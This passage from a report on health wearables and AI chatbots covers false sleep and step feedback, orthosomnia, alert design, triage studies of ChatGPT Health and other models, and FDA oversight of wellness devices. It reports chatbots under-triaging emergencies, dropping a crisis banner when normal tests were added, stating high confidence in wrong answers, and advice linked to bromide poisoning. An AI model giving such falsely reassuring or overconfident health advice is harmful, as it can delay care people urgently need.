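*Manipulating sleep duration perception changes cognitive performance* reports another experiment, which varied both how long people slept and how long they believed they had slept. People who slept for five hours and knew it had more slow brain waves while awake, a sign of sleepiness. The increase was smaller if they believed they had slept for eight hours, so the false belief seemed to soften the effect of a short night. People who slept for eight hours but believed it was five showed no increase. The researchers call for further studies with outcomes chosen in advance.

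The loop would require a bad score to make the next night worse, and none of these results shows that it does. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, tested for this effect in 54 healthy sleepers. After a week of sleep diaries, each person received an email with an invented sleep score of either 92 or 22 out of 100. The bad score came in red with an unhappy face. Over the following week, the groups did not differ significantly in anxiety, in how active their minds were at bedtime or in the sleep they recorded.

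The study's result is reassuring about a single bad score for someone who sleeps well, but less informative about a watch that gives a new score every morning. The participants also thought the score came from their own diaries, so it lacked the authority of a sensor reading. The study was also too small to rule out a modest effect.

### False step counts

In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) gave Apple Watches to adults with little experience of activity tracking and hid the step count for the first week. For the next four weeks, some people saw their true count, while others saw one that was 40% too low or too high. Someone in the low group who took 7,000 steps would see 4,200.

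The table shows the average change from the first week, or from the first laboratory visit, for three groups of 40 or 41 people. Mental health is scored from 1 to 5, where higher is better.

| Measure | True count | Count 40% too low | Count 40% too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.6 |
| Average blood pressure (mmHg) | −2.4 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
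| Steps actually walked per day | +211 | 0 | −275 |

Compared with people who saw their true count, those who saw one that was too low ended with worse mental health, lower self-esteem, a faster heart rate and higher blood pressure. They also ate more fatty food and less fruit and vegetables. No group significantly changed how much it walked, so changes in walking did not cause these differences. If the worry did raise people's heart rates, a watch would record the rise and could present it as further evidence of poor fitness.

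However, heart rate rose almost as much in people whose count was too high, even though they had no bad news to worry about. Something other than discouragement may have caused the rise, or the rise in the true-count group may have been unusually small. More than half of the blood pressure gap came from a fall in the true-count group. The heart-rate and blood-pressure results were barely significant. Zahrt and colleagues tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and they call all their results preliminary. Mood and diet fit the nocebo explanation better because they were worse only in the group with the low count.

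Other studies of beliefs about exercise have also had mixed results. Zahrt and colleagues describe an experiment in which hotel cleaners learned that their work counted as exercise. A month later they had lost weight and had lower blood pressure than a comparison group. A similar attempt with healthy adolescents did not improve their health.

### Orthosomnia and repeated checking

Orthosomnia is an excessive preoccupation with perfect sleep, often reinforced by sleep data. This preoccupation can make sleep worse. Orthosomnia is not an established diagnosis. An early report described three people who were preoccupied with tracking their sleep and felt unrested during the day. Case reports like this show that the problem exists but not how common it is or whether the tracker caused it.

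Estimates of how common orthosomnia is depend on the definition. *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* counted people as having it if they owned a sleep tracker, had symptoms of insomnia, worried a lot about sleep and did not have severe general anxiety. Of 523 people surveyed, 3.0%, 8.6% or 14.0% met these criteria, depending on how much worry the researchers required. Those who met them had worse insomnia than the rest, partly because insomnia symptoms were one of the criteria.

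*Development of a scale for measuring orthosomnia* (Guldbrandsen, Baron and colleagues, 2025) describes a questionnaire that does not require a tracker. It measures how much concern about sleep interferes with a person's life and how rigid their sleep habits are. People with higher scores also tended to be more perfectionist and more anxious about their health. Answers about tracking correlated only modestly with interference (0.33) and rigidity (0.36), while interference and rigidity correlated with each other at 0.60. This suggests that preoccupation with sleep can exist without a device, and that many people track their sleep without becoming preoccupied.

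Heart data can lead to repeated checking too. A man with atrial fibrillation who feels his heart flutter can record an ECG on his watch within a minute. A normal result calms him, but he may come to rely on that reassurance and record another at the next flutter. An unclear result gives him a reason to try again at once, and the worry can make his heart race. The patient mentioned earlier, whose atrial fibrillation notifications led to repeated visits to emergency rooms and doctors, may have been in a similar cycle. But a recording made during symptoms can help a doctor, so the number of recordings alone does not show whether checking has become a problem.

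Worried users can also check by repeatedly rephrasing a question to a chatbot. The answer can change, as Fowler's heart grades did, so someone who asks again for reassurance may get a worse answer, which gives them another reason to ask.

### Whether monitoring makes people anxious

Surveys cannot show whether monitoring causes anxiety or anxious people monitor more. *Sleep Health, Individual Characteristics, Lifestyle Factors, and Marathon Completion Time* reports that runners in the 2016 London Marathon who used a sleep tracker were less satisfied with their sleep than those who did not. The tracker may have made them preoccupied with sleep, or its inaccurate readings may have convinced them that they slept badly. Runners who already slept badly may also have been more likely to buy a tracker.

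Some experimental evidence suggests that monitoring can cause worry. Robson and colleagues cite work showing that watching the clock at night can increase worry and disturb sleep, even in healthy sleepers. However, the two trials that gave trackers to people with insomnia did not find that the trackers made them more anxious.

One of these trials, *A useful tool or a new challenge?* (2023), compared 14 patients who wore a Fitbit for four weeks with 12 who only kept a diary. Both groups slept better by the end, and anxiety did not differ significantly between them. With so few patients, the trial could have detected only a large effect.

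The other, bigger trial, *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables* (Spina, Andrillon and colleagues, 2023), gave 113 people a Fitbit and a headband that measured brain waves. Half could see their data and had a psychologist's help in interpreting it. The other half got general education about sleep and could not see their data. After five weeks, anxiety was slightly higher in the group that saw its data, but the difference was small enough to be chance (0.17). Anxiety fell a little among those who got only education and did not clearly fall among those who saw their data, which is a weak hint that the data kept some worry going.

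Averages can also hide a minority who react badly. If seeing the data made 5% of people much more anxious, Spina's feedback group of 57 would have included about three of them, too few to move the average much.

Causation probably runs in both directions. People who are perfectionist or anxious about their health seem more prone to preoccupation with sleep, and bad feedback can make some people feel worse. But the evidence does not support the broader claim that trackers make most users anxious.

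### When feedback helps

Spina and colleagues also found a benefit. Both groups started at about 17 on a scale where 15 or more indicates at least moderate insomnia. The group that saw its data ended at 11.2 and the other at 13.3, an effect size of 0.51. In the first group, 59% still met the criteria for insomnia disorder, compared with 78% in the second, though that difference could be due to chance.

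This may be partly because the data was often good news. People with insomnia tend to underestimate their sleep, and at the start these participants reported sleeping 39 minutes less per night than the Fitbit recorded. A psychologist explained why the two figures differed, using each person's own nights as examples. In two earlier experiments that Spina and colleagues describe, people with insomnia who learned to compare their own estimates with a sensor's also became less anxious about sleep.

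The good news was not entirely accurate, because Fitbits tend to overestimate sleep in people with insomnia. The benefit was smaller than that of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, which has an average effect size of 0.85. The trial tested the data and the guidance together, so it does not show that a score on a watch would have helped without the guidance.

Unprompted messages can improve sleep as well. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers* reports a microrandomised trial, which repeatedly decides at random whether to send each person a message, so that researchers can compare the same person's behaviour with and without one. One group of workers slept longer after messages telling them they had slept less than their own target. Another group, whose habits were already fairly healthy, showed no clear benefit. A company that sent such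 messages to everyone would therefore interrupt many people who have little to gain.

The evidence on physical activity is less consistent. According to Zahrt and colleagues, some reviews of trials found that trackers increased activity or reduced weight, while others found no benefit, or even harm, when they compared trackers with another programme instead of with no help. In their own trial, people who saw their true step count reported better mental health and a healthier diet than in the first week, but they did not walk significantly more and reported slightly worse physical functioning. Every group saw a step count after the first week, so some of these changes might have happened without one.

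A fourth group in that trial saw their true count and also watched short videos about how beliefs about exercise can affect health. They learned to regard housework and other everyday effort as exercise. Compared with people who saw only the count, they became more positive about their activity and reported better physical functioning, again without walking more. An assistant could easily give this kind of explanation, but it could also falsely reassure someone who hardly moves that she is doing enough.

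These benefits are hard to weigh against the harm in the false-feedback experiments. The effect of 0.79 on alertness comes from comparing invented bad news to invented good news on a single day, while Spina's 0.51 comes from comparing real data plus guidance to education over five weeks. Real feedback also mixes good and bad news, and its effect probably depends on the mixture and on who explains it.

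None of these trials used a chatbot, so they don't show whether an AI coach would help more or do more harm. It could do some of the psychologist's work by explaining why a watch's sleep data differ from how its owner felt they slept. It could also invent a cause for a bad night, as the small models tested by Zhu and colleagues often did, and give the user a new worry.

### Rewording an alert

Lee and Calvo argue that designers should plan for readings that are wrong or ambiguous, because better sensors and models will not remove every error. They identify five choices that affect how a user experiences a message:

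- how much of the data to show
- when to send the message
- whether to ask the user something or tell her what to do
- how confident to sound
- whether she can correct the interpretation

Someone who asks about her heart rate probably wants the number, but the same number in an unexpected alert may frighten her. Lee and Calvo suggest using real-time alerts mainly for higher-risk cases, and answers on request or daily and weekly summaries for the rest.

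The message in the woman's meeting might have read, "High stress detected. Heart rate 88. Stop and rest now." A version that follows the proposal could arrive after the meeting and read, "Your heart was beating faster than usual this morning. Coffee, exercise, excitement or worry could explain it, but the watch's data can't show which. Was it one of these, or something else?"

| Design choice | Original alert | Reworded alert |
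|---|---|---|
| How much to show | The exact heart rate | The change, with the number available if she asks |
| When to speak | During the meeting | Afterwards, because nothing suggests an emergency |
| Ask or direct | Orders her to rest | Asks what was happening |
| Confidence | Presents stress as a fact | Gives several explanations and admits uncertainty |
| Correction | None | Lets her choose a cause or reject the suggestions |

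If she chooses coffee, the software can drop the stress label and take her answer into account next time. Lee and Calvo also want users to be able to pass high-risk alerts to a health professional.

They also propose that the software show less data, sound less certain and ask more questions when it detects that a user may be anxious. But the software would have to infer anxiety from the same ambiguous signals that led it to mistake coffee for stress. It would also withhold detail from some users because of a guess about their state of mind, and some of them would prefer to see the data.

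Gentler wording has drawbacks even when the software guesses correctly. Questions take effort to answer, and someone who gets several a day may stop reading them. A user can also choose the wrong explanation. If she tells the software that coffee caused what is really atrial fibrillation, and it stops alerting her as a result, her diagnosis could be delayed. For a dangerous reading, a direct instruction is probably safer than a question.

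Lee and Calvo make a design argument in a short workshop paper and report no trial. The closest evidence for asking questions first is Chakraborty's one-person migraine trial, which measured false warnings, not worry. A microrandomised trial like the one with Japanese workers could test the wording directly by randomly choosing a blunt or gentler version of each non-urgent alert. Researchers could compare users' heart rates over the next half-hour, how often they rechecked them and how anxious they felt that evening. The researchers would also need to record whether people were slower to seek care after the gentler version when something was wrong.

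## False reassurance and misplaced reliance

False reassurance is unjustified confidence that one is well, and it can delay care a person needs. A user can draw it from a watch that sends no alert, a normal result from a measurement that could not have detected her problem, or a model's calming answer. It is one form of misplaced reliance, which also includes rejecting good advice.

### What a missing alert means

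The Apple Watch's hypertension feature flags 41.2% of people with undiagnosed hypertension. In a group of 10,000 users with 1,000 undiagnosed cases, 588 people with hypertension and 8,307 of the 9,000 without it would get no alert. Of these 8,895 people, 6.6% have hypertension, compared with 10% of the whole group, so getting no alert is only weak evidence that a user doesn't have it.

An alert is much stronger evidence of hypertension than a missing alert is evidence against it. An alert multiplies the odds of hypertension by about 5.4 (41.2% ÷ 7.7%), while a missing alert multiplies them by 0.64 (58.8% ÷ 92.3%). The table shows what this means for different groups of US adults, as the University of Utah reports.

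| Group | Chance of hypertension beforehand | Chance after no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 14% | 10% |
| Hispanic adults | 24% | 17% |
| Non-Hispanic Black adults | 36% | 26% |
| 60 and over | 45% | 34% |

Not getting a hypertension alert is least reassuring for the people most at risk. A person aged 60 or over who gets no alert still has about a one-in-three chance of having hypertension. Among all eligible adults who get no alert, MedTech Dive reports that about 79% do not have hypertension, which means about 21% do.

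In the clearance documents that the FDA published, Apple warns that people who get no notification from the watch's hypertension feature may still have hypertension. It adds that the feature sends nothing if the watch has collected too little data, so a missing alert may only mean that the user did not wear the watch enough.

Some users still take the absence of an alert to mean that they don't have hypertension. *Wearable hypertension alerts aren’t meeting their promise, experts say* (Healthcare Brew, 2026) reports that several patients of Jordana Cohen, who led the national analysis, responded to a hypertension diagnosis by saying that their watch hadn't alerted them. High-quality measurements in a doctor's office find about 71% of undiagnosed cases, so a 50-year-old woman who skips her yearly check because her watch hasn't alerted her is relying on the less sensitive test.

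Cohen would accept more false alerts to miss fewer cases, since a false alert mostly leads to a blood pressure check the person should have had anyway. An editorial quoted in The Independent's *Warning issued over Apple Watch blood pressure alert* makes a related criticism, that doctors expect a screening test to be good at ruling a disease out. But a more sensitive setting would also alarm many more healthy people. And a missing alert does harm only when it leads someone to skip a check they would otherwise have had. Cohen's patients show that this can happen, but not how often.

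### A normal reading of the wrong thing

Suppose a 55-year-old man feels pressure in his chest and records an ECG on his watch. After 30 seconds it shows "sinus rhythm", the normal result. He decides to wait and see.

Apple warns that its ECG app cannot detect a heart attack, a blood clot or a stroke, and that a sinus rhythm result doesn't mean the user is healthy. It advises anyone with chest pain or pressure to call the emergency services.

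The app checks whether the upper and lower chambers of the heart are beating in step, and it does this well. In a trial of about 600 people, it detected atrial fibrillation with 98.3% sensitivity and 99.6% specificity, counting only the recordings it could classify. In a heart attack, a blocked artery deprives part of the heart muscle of blood. This can change the shape of the ECG trace while the rhythm stays regular, and the change may be visible only from certain angles. A watch on the wrist records one view of the heart, compared with 12 in a hospital ECG.

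*Multichannel Electrocardiograms Obtained by a Smartwatch for the Diagnosis of ST-Segment Changes* describes how to get more views of the heart from a smartwatch. The user has to take the watch off and hold it against several places on the chest and abdomen, and a cardiologist has to read the traces. Few people with chest pain will do this at home, and those who try would lose time.

If a regular rhythm is about as common in people having a heart attack as in other people with chest pain, the man's reading gives no information about his risk. If his symptoms gave him a 10% chance of a heart attack, he still has a 10% chance. The app's high accuracy makes the mistake more likely, because he may assume that a device so good at checking rhythm is also good at detecting heart attacks.

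People can also mistake a normal reading for a sign of illness. *The electrocardiogram on the wrist* (Zenzes, Seba and Portocarrero Vivero-Fäh, 2023) describes a 27-year-old man with left-sided chest pain who panicked after overinterpreting unremarkable ECGs from his smartwatch. He ended up in an emergency department.

### How ChatGPT Health judged urgency

A chatbot can reassure someone whose readings are worrying. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested this within days of ChatGPT Health's launch in January, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage is advice to seek care less urgently than the case requires, and over-triage is advice to seek it more urgently than required.

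The researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests or vital signs. They ran each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. Three physicians decided which advice was right. They accepted two neighbouring levels of urgency for half of the vignettes, and the table covers the other half, which had one right answer.

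| Right advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

The 52% that made the headlines represents 33 of 64 responses, which came from four vignettes in 16 variants each. The vignettes covered only two illnesses, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin lets acids build up in the blood. The asthma case accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. ChatGPT Health pointed out that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but described his ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In all 33 misses it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to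 48 hours.

The team later added four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplement lists no under-triage in 128 responses to these, which lowers the rate across all six emergencies to 33 of 192, or 17%. A referee made the same point in the journal's *Peer Review File*, and added that the 16 variants hardly changed the advice, so the 960 responses were not 960 separate tests. ChatGPT Health seems to have recognised dramatic emergencies but often underestimated one that was still developing.

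The over-triage figure also comes from only four scenarios. Most of the over-triage was by a single step, from home care to a scheduled appointment, and ChatGPT Health sent none of these patients to an emergency department. It over-triaged one scenario, a young adult with bright red rectal bleeding, in 31 of 32 responses, but many patients with that symptom would probably want a doctor's opinion anyway.

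The results on medical test data are the most relevant to connected health assistants. When the researchers added objective findings, accuracy on the clear cases rose from 55% to 78% and over-triage of home-care cases fell from 95% to 34%, because findings such as a negative throat swab made symptoms such as a sore throat less worrying. This is good evidence that data can prevent needless alarm.

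In the ketoacidosis case, however, the data seemed to have been falsely reassuring. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 16 responses based on symptoms alone, but missed the emergency in 5 of 16 when it also had test results. Several of its explanations described normal potassium, kidney function or vital signs as reassuring, though the ketoacidosis was still dangerous. The numbers are small, and the effect of adding data was not statistically significant across all the emergency cases. Still, a connected assistant will often receive one abnormal reading among dozens of normal ones.

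Normal results also affected a safety feature for people at risk of suicide. In one scenario, ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms. When the message also included normal blood tests, the banner never appeared, although a blood test cannot show whether someone is in danger. Further scenarios revealed no simple rule, so users would have no way to know when to expect the banner. In one, it appeared more often with test results than without, and in 10 of 14 vignettes it never appeared.

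Reassurance from other people had a smaller effect. In the borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 13% of responses when a friend or relative played down the symptoms, compared with 3% otherwise. Nearly all of its answers still stayed within the range the physicians accepted. The patient's race and sex made no significant difference, but the test was too small to rule out a difference.

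OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, and that it continuously updates the model, according to Pulse.

### The same cases in other formats

The first part of OpenAI's reply has some support. Ramaswamy's team gave ChatGPT Health instructions that people rarely give a chatbot. It had to use only the information in the message and choose one of four letters even if it would normally ask a question.

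In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the basic version of all 60 vignettes. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in Australia, where they work. They used the original prompt and three alternatives, which changed the wording of the question, the form of the answer or both.

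| Wording of the question | Form of the answer | Acceptable answers, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with an explanation | 82% | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 81% | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 79% | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 84% | 21% |

The same six models missed between 17% and 50% of the same emergencies, depending on the format. The 50% is close to the original headline figure but has a different cause. In free text, the models typically told the patient with possible ketoacidosis to check her glucose and ketones, to see someone that day, and to go to the emergency department if the results were high or she could not check. Two AI judges had to convert this advice into one of the four letters and often chose the one for "within 24–48 hours". All the free-text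 misses arose this way. A physician who reviewed two such answers considered both safe.

Forcing a model to choose a letter can also make it look worse. In an earlier experiment with a similar asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in none of 25 attempts with letters and in all 25 with free answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues first concluded that natural conversation substantially improves AI triage. They withdrew that general claim after the larger test, in which models did slightly worse when they gave free answers to questions in patients' wording.

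Their own design has a weakness. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so a different score may reflect different advice as well as different marking.

The broad claim that AI chatbots miss half of all emergencies does not hold up after the replication. But the replication does not change what ChatGPT Health answered in January, and it did not test the crisis banner. The asthma emergency also stayed difficult in every format. When its vignette gave only symptoms, at most a third of the answers sent the patient to the emergency department. Whether that is a failure depends on the standard, because the reviewing physician did not agree that the emergency department was the only right choice.

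### Asking before advising

The models' conditional answers point to a weakness in both studies, which did not let the conversation continue. A nurse taking such a call would ask about the glucose reading before deciding.

*CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tests whether models recognise when they need to ask for more information. Its 500 cases, rebuilt from medical dialogues and consultations, present each patient's information in up to three steps. At each step, the model should take one of four actions: ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a non-urgent appointment or recommend urgent care. If the message is "I feel dizzy. What should I do?", for example, the model should ask for more information.

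Eleven models answered at 269 steps. When they needed more information, asking for it was the main action in only 19% of their answers. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a non-urgent appointment too early. A user who receives a recommendation may stop there and never mention the symptom that would have changed it. Models did better when the case was plainly urgent, recommending urgent care in about three-quarters of such cases.

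The benchmark also shows why a single accuracy score can mislead. With the short instruction, GPT-5.5 missed only 10% of urgent cases, but it recommended professional care in 57% of the cases that did not need it, or did not need it yet. Gemini Pro made that mistake in only 15% of cases, but it failed to recommend professional care in 64% of the cases that needed it. Gemini Pro is therefore more likely to reassure users falsely, while GPT-5.5 is more likely to waste their time.

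Models probably ask questions more often than the 19% figure suggests, because an AI grader reduced each response to one action and many responses mix several. When Hua and colleagues sent the dizziness message to ChatGPT, it asked questions only after a long passage of advice and emergency warnings, which a dizzy person might not finish reading. They also limited responses to about 225 words, which may have cut off some questions.

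Two other tests from 2026 found lower rates of missed emergencies than the ChatGPT Health study, though with different cases. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies, or 5.5%. Of all their errors, 97% overstated the urgency. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing and the lungs, and found that the rate of under-triage differed between models. Among 50 high-risk responses per model, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

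These results fit poorly with OpenAI's figure of more than 99% for its latest models, but they don't refute it, because the models and cases differ. None of these tests gave a model weeks of wearable data. The vignettes contained at most a snapshot, such as one oxygen level, which was already labelled and relevant. A connected assistant would have to find that reading in a long record with gaps and faulty values before judging the urgency.

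### What people do with the answer

In all these tests, the researchers supplied the facts and nobody had to act on the advice. Real users decide what to mention, interpret the reply and then choose what to do.

Healthcare Brew (2026) mentions a UK study in which ordinary chatbots triaged users wrongly most of the time. The researchers, at the University of Oxford, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

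When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56%. People who used the same models managed at most 35% and 44% respectively, no better than the people without a chatbot. The models, including GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but part of the gap came from users, who left out details or did not take up a correct suggestion.

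A wearable could help with the first of these failures because it supplies facts that a user would forget or describe badly, such as how long her heart rate has been high. It can't show where she feels pain or that the pain began suddenly.

People also find it hard to tell good advice from bad. The *Peer Review File* cites an experiment in the journal NEJM AI in which people were equally likely to pursue medical advice from a language model whatever the quality of the advice. This is worrying, although people's intentions in an experiment may not match what they do when they are ill.

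Evidence from actual patients is more limited. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews studies of AI triage tools, which differ from general chatbots. In one study, 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have ignored correct advice, while others may have gone elsewhere for care or recognised that the tool was too cautious. The figure does not show how many patients were in each group. In another study, only about ten people received overly urgent advice, and 60% of them meant to follow it.

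None of the reviewed studies reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage, and one found that patients reached appropriate care sooner. This is somewhat reassuring, but studies with a few hundred patients can easily miss rare, serious harms.

### Why body data can make an answer seem objective

An AI model could tell someone with a tight chest, "You're probably fine." With access to their body data, it could instead say, "Your resting heart rate averaged 58 this week, your oxygen level was 97% and your ECG showed sinus rhythm, so a heart problem is unlikely." The second reply sounds like a test result. All three readings may be accurate, but none of them can rule out a heart attack, so the model is wrong to draw that conclusion from them.

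The user can confirm each number in her watch's app, which may increase her trust in the whole answer, although she has checked only the numbers. Because the data are her own, the answer can also seem specific to her when much of it comes from general patterns in the model's training text. Precise figures can make the method seem precise too, even when the model would weigh them differently if she asked again, as it did with Fowler's heart grades.

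This explanation is plausible but needs a direct test. Researchers could give people the same wrong advice with and without their own readings and compare how many follow it. They could also vary whether the readings are relevant to the problem.

Many users would struggle to spot the faulty step. *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust* (Boxall, 2026) cites a UK poll of 2,000 adults in which 60% had at some point looked at their wearable data without understanding it. A chatbot's stated confidence is little help. In the psychiatric test by Weilnhammer and colleagues, the chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of their answers, including all 23 in which they missed an emergency.

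Doctors can also trust the data too much or too little. Tammy Brady, a specialist in children's blood pressure, told Healthcare Brew that she now asks patients which device they used, because a doctor might mistake a wearable's estimate for a reading from a proper home monitor. Boxall showed his wearable data to several doctors, nurses and paramedics over a month, and all of them dismissed it as unreliable. Their tests found nothing wrong, so the dismissal did him no harm. But dismissing all wearable data would also mean ignoring a watch ECG that showed atrial fibrillation, which is far better evidence than a sleep score.

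### Reported harms

Doctors have published a few cases of people harmed after relying on a chatbot. In one, a man had a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain that can precede a stroke. He relied on a wrong explanation from ChatGPT and got treatment late. In another, doctors in Seattle treated a 60-year-old man for bromide poisoning. He had replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT. The doctors never saw his conversation, so they could not establish exactly what ChatGPT had advised.

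CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* links to a report about a man who sued OpenAI over what he alleges was bad medical advice. The lawsuit does not establish that the advice was bad or that it injured him.

Neither of the two medical cases depended on wearable data. They show that the harm is possible but not how often it happens, since doctors have no reason to write up a patient whom a chatbot correctly sent to hospital. Even a very low rate could matter. If one in a million of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT health questions each week came to serious harm, that would be 300 people a week.

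### The cost of ignoring good advice

The strongest evidence against general distrust of medical AI comes from a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026. In its system, MAI-DxO, several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and challenge one another. The system works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests before it commits to an answer. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for physicians who could use reference materials. On more ordinary emergency cases, it scored 80%, compared with 47% for physicians.

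These are large gaps, and the second is more relevant to most patients. They also answer one criticism of the triage tests, because MAI-DxO had to gather its information rather than receive it all at once. 박 (2026), in the Korean news report *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relays the objection that the physicians were internists or general practitioners, while specialists or teams would normally handle cases as hard as those from the journal. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation also did not establish whether patients would fare better. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, to study the system with real patients.

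In a simulated case, the AI gets an accurate answer to every question and a result for every test, but a worried person at home may provide neither. The Microsoft and Oxford results are therefore compatible. AI can reason about a case better than many doctors and still fail to help someone who describes her symptoms poorly or ignores its answer.

If a model's advice is usually better than the user's own judgement, rejecting it can lead to more mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right advice in 80 of 100 cases, while the user alone would be right in 60. If she always followed the model, she would be right 80 times. If she ignored half of its advice at random, she would be right only about 70 times. To do better than 80, she would have to reject mostly wrong answers, which is hard when right and wrong answers are worded with equal confidence.

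This sum treats all mistakes as equal, but wrong advice to stay at home can be fatal, whereas wrong advice to see a doctor can lead to expense and needless tests. A user with worrying symptoms therefore has good reason to act on an urgent answer and to be more sceptical of a reassuring one. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), which reports on the ChatGPT Health study, similarly advises people with chest pain, shortness of breath or other worrying symptoms to seek care directly, but does not suggest that consumers give up AI health tools.

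Many uses carry less risk. In *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, Lin lists tasks where chatbots can help, including explaining medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for an appointment. These tasks lead to a conversation with a doctor, who can correct the chatbot's errors. If the man with pressure in his chest goes to bed reassured by a normal ECG and a fluent explanation, no doctor has the chance to correct the error.

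## How health claims for consumer devices are regulated

The maker's stated purpose for a health feature mostly determines whether a regulator checks it before people rely on it. The ECG app that showed "sinus rhythm" to the man with pressure in his chest is a medical device, so Apple had to give the FDA evidence of its accuracy. Apple did not have to do this for the sleep score on the same watch.

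### One sensor, three messages

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or for affecting the structure or function of the body. The FDA infers this intent from the maker's statements, the product's design and how the maker sells it. Two watches with identical sensors can therefore differ in legal status.

Suppose a company sells a watch that estimates blood pressure from the pulse signal. The table shows how the FDA's current policy would probably treat three messages based on the same estimate.

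| Message | Probable status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "See how your blood pressure estimate changes with sleep and exercise." | Wellness product, if the company has validated the values | Concerns fitness and mentions no disease |
| "Your estimate is outside this app's wellness range. A health professional's opinion may be helpful." | Wellness product, on the same condition | Suggests an evaluation without naming a disease or treatment |
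| "Your readings suggest hypertension. See your doctor about treatment." | Medical device | Names a disease and recommends medical action |

The third message is the clearest for someone with hypertension and the only one that makes the watch a medical device. A company that wants to avoid regulation therefore has a reason to keep its messages vague.

The maker of a medical device must generally register it, follow rules on manufacturing and labelling, and report serious injuries and some malfunctions. Before selling a moderate-risk device, the maker must usually also show the FDA that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market, a process called clearance. The FDA does not enforce these requirements for wellness products.

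### The dispute over WHOOP

In 2016 Congress narrowed the legal definition of a medical device to exclude software that is intended to encourage a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease. The 2019 version of the FDA's wellness policy gave similar treatment to hardware that was intended only for general wellness and posed a low risk. But the law firm Covington (2026) explains that while the law excludes the software, the FDA has simply chosen not to enforce the rules for the hardware. The FDA can reverse that decision without Congress.

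In May 2025 the FDA questioned WHOOP about Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that gave users a daily estimate of their systolic and diastolic blood pressure. WHOOP replied that the feature was for wellness and therefore was not a medical device. The FDA rejected this argument in a warning letter of 14 July, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025), on the grounds that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. The feature's design supported the FDA's view, since a gauge used green, yellow and orange to indicate a target range.

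The FDA considered WHOOP's disclaimers too weak to outweigh what the product was designed to do, and cited evidence that people were using it to monitor their hypertension.

The FDA also explained how a wrong estimate could harm someone. A man with hypertension might see falsely low readings on his wristband every morning. When his doctor's cuff correctly shows high blood pressure, the doctor may, because of the wristband readings, attribute the result to white coat hypertension, a rise in blood pressure that occurs in medical settings. The man would then go untreated.

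Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported on 14 August that WHOOP would not disable its blood pressure feature. On 16 September the FDA extended its warning to all brands. Its *Do Not Use Unauthorized Devices for Measuring Blood Pressure* (2025) told people to avoid any watch or ring that claims to measure blood pressure but lacks FDA authorisation. It warned that a missed change could delay care and that a false alert could lead to unnecessary treatment.

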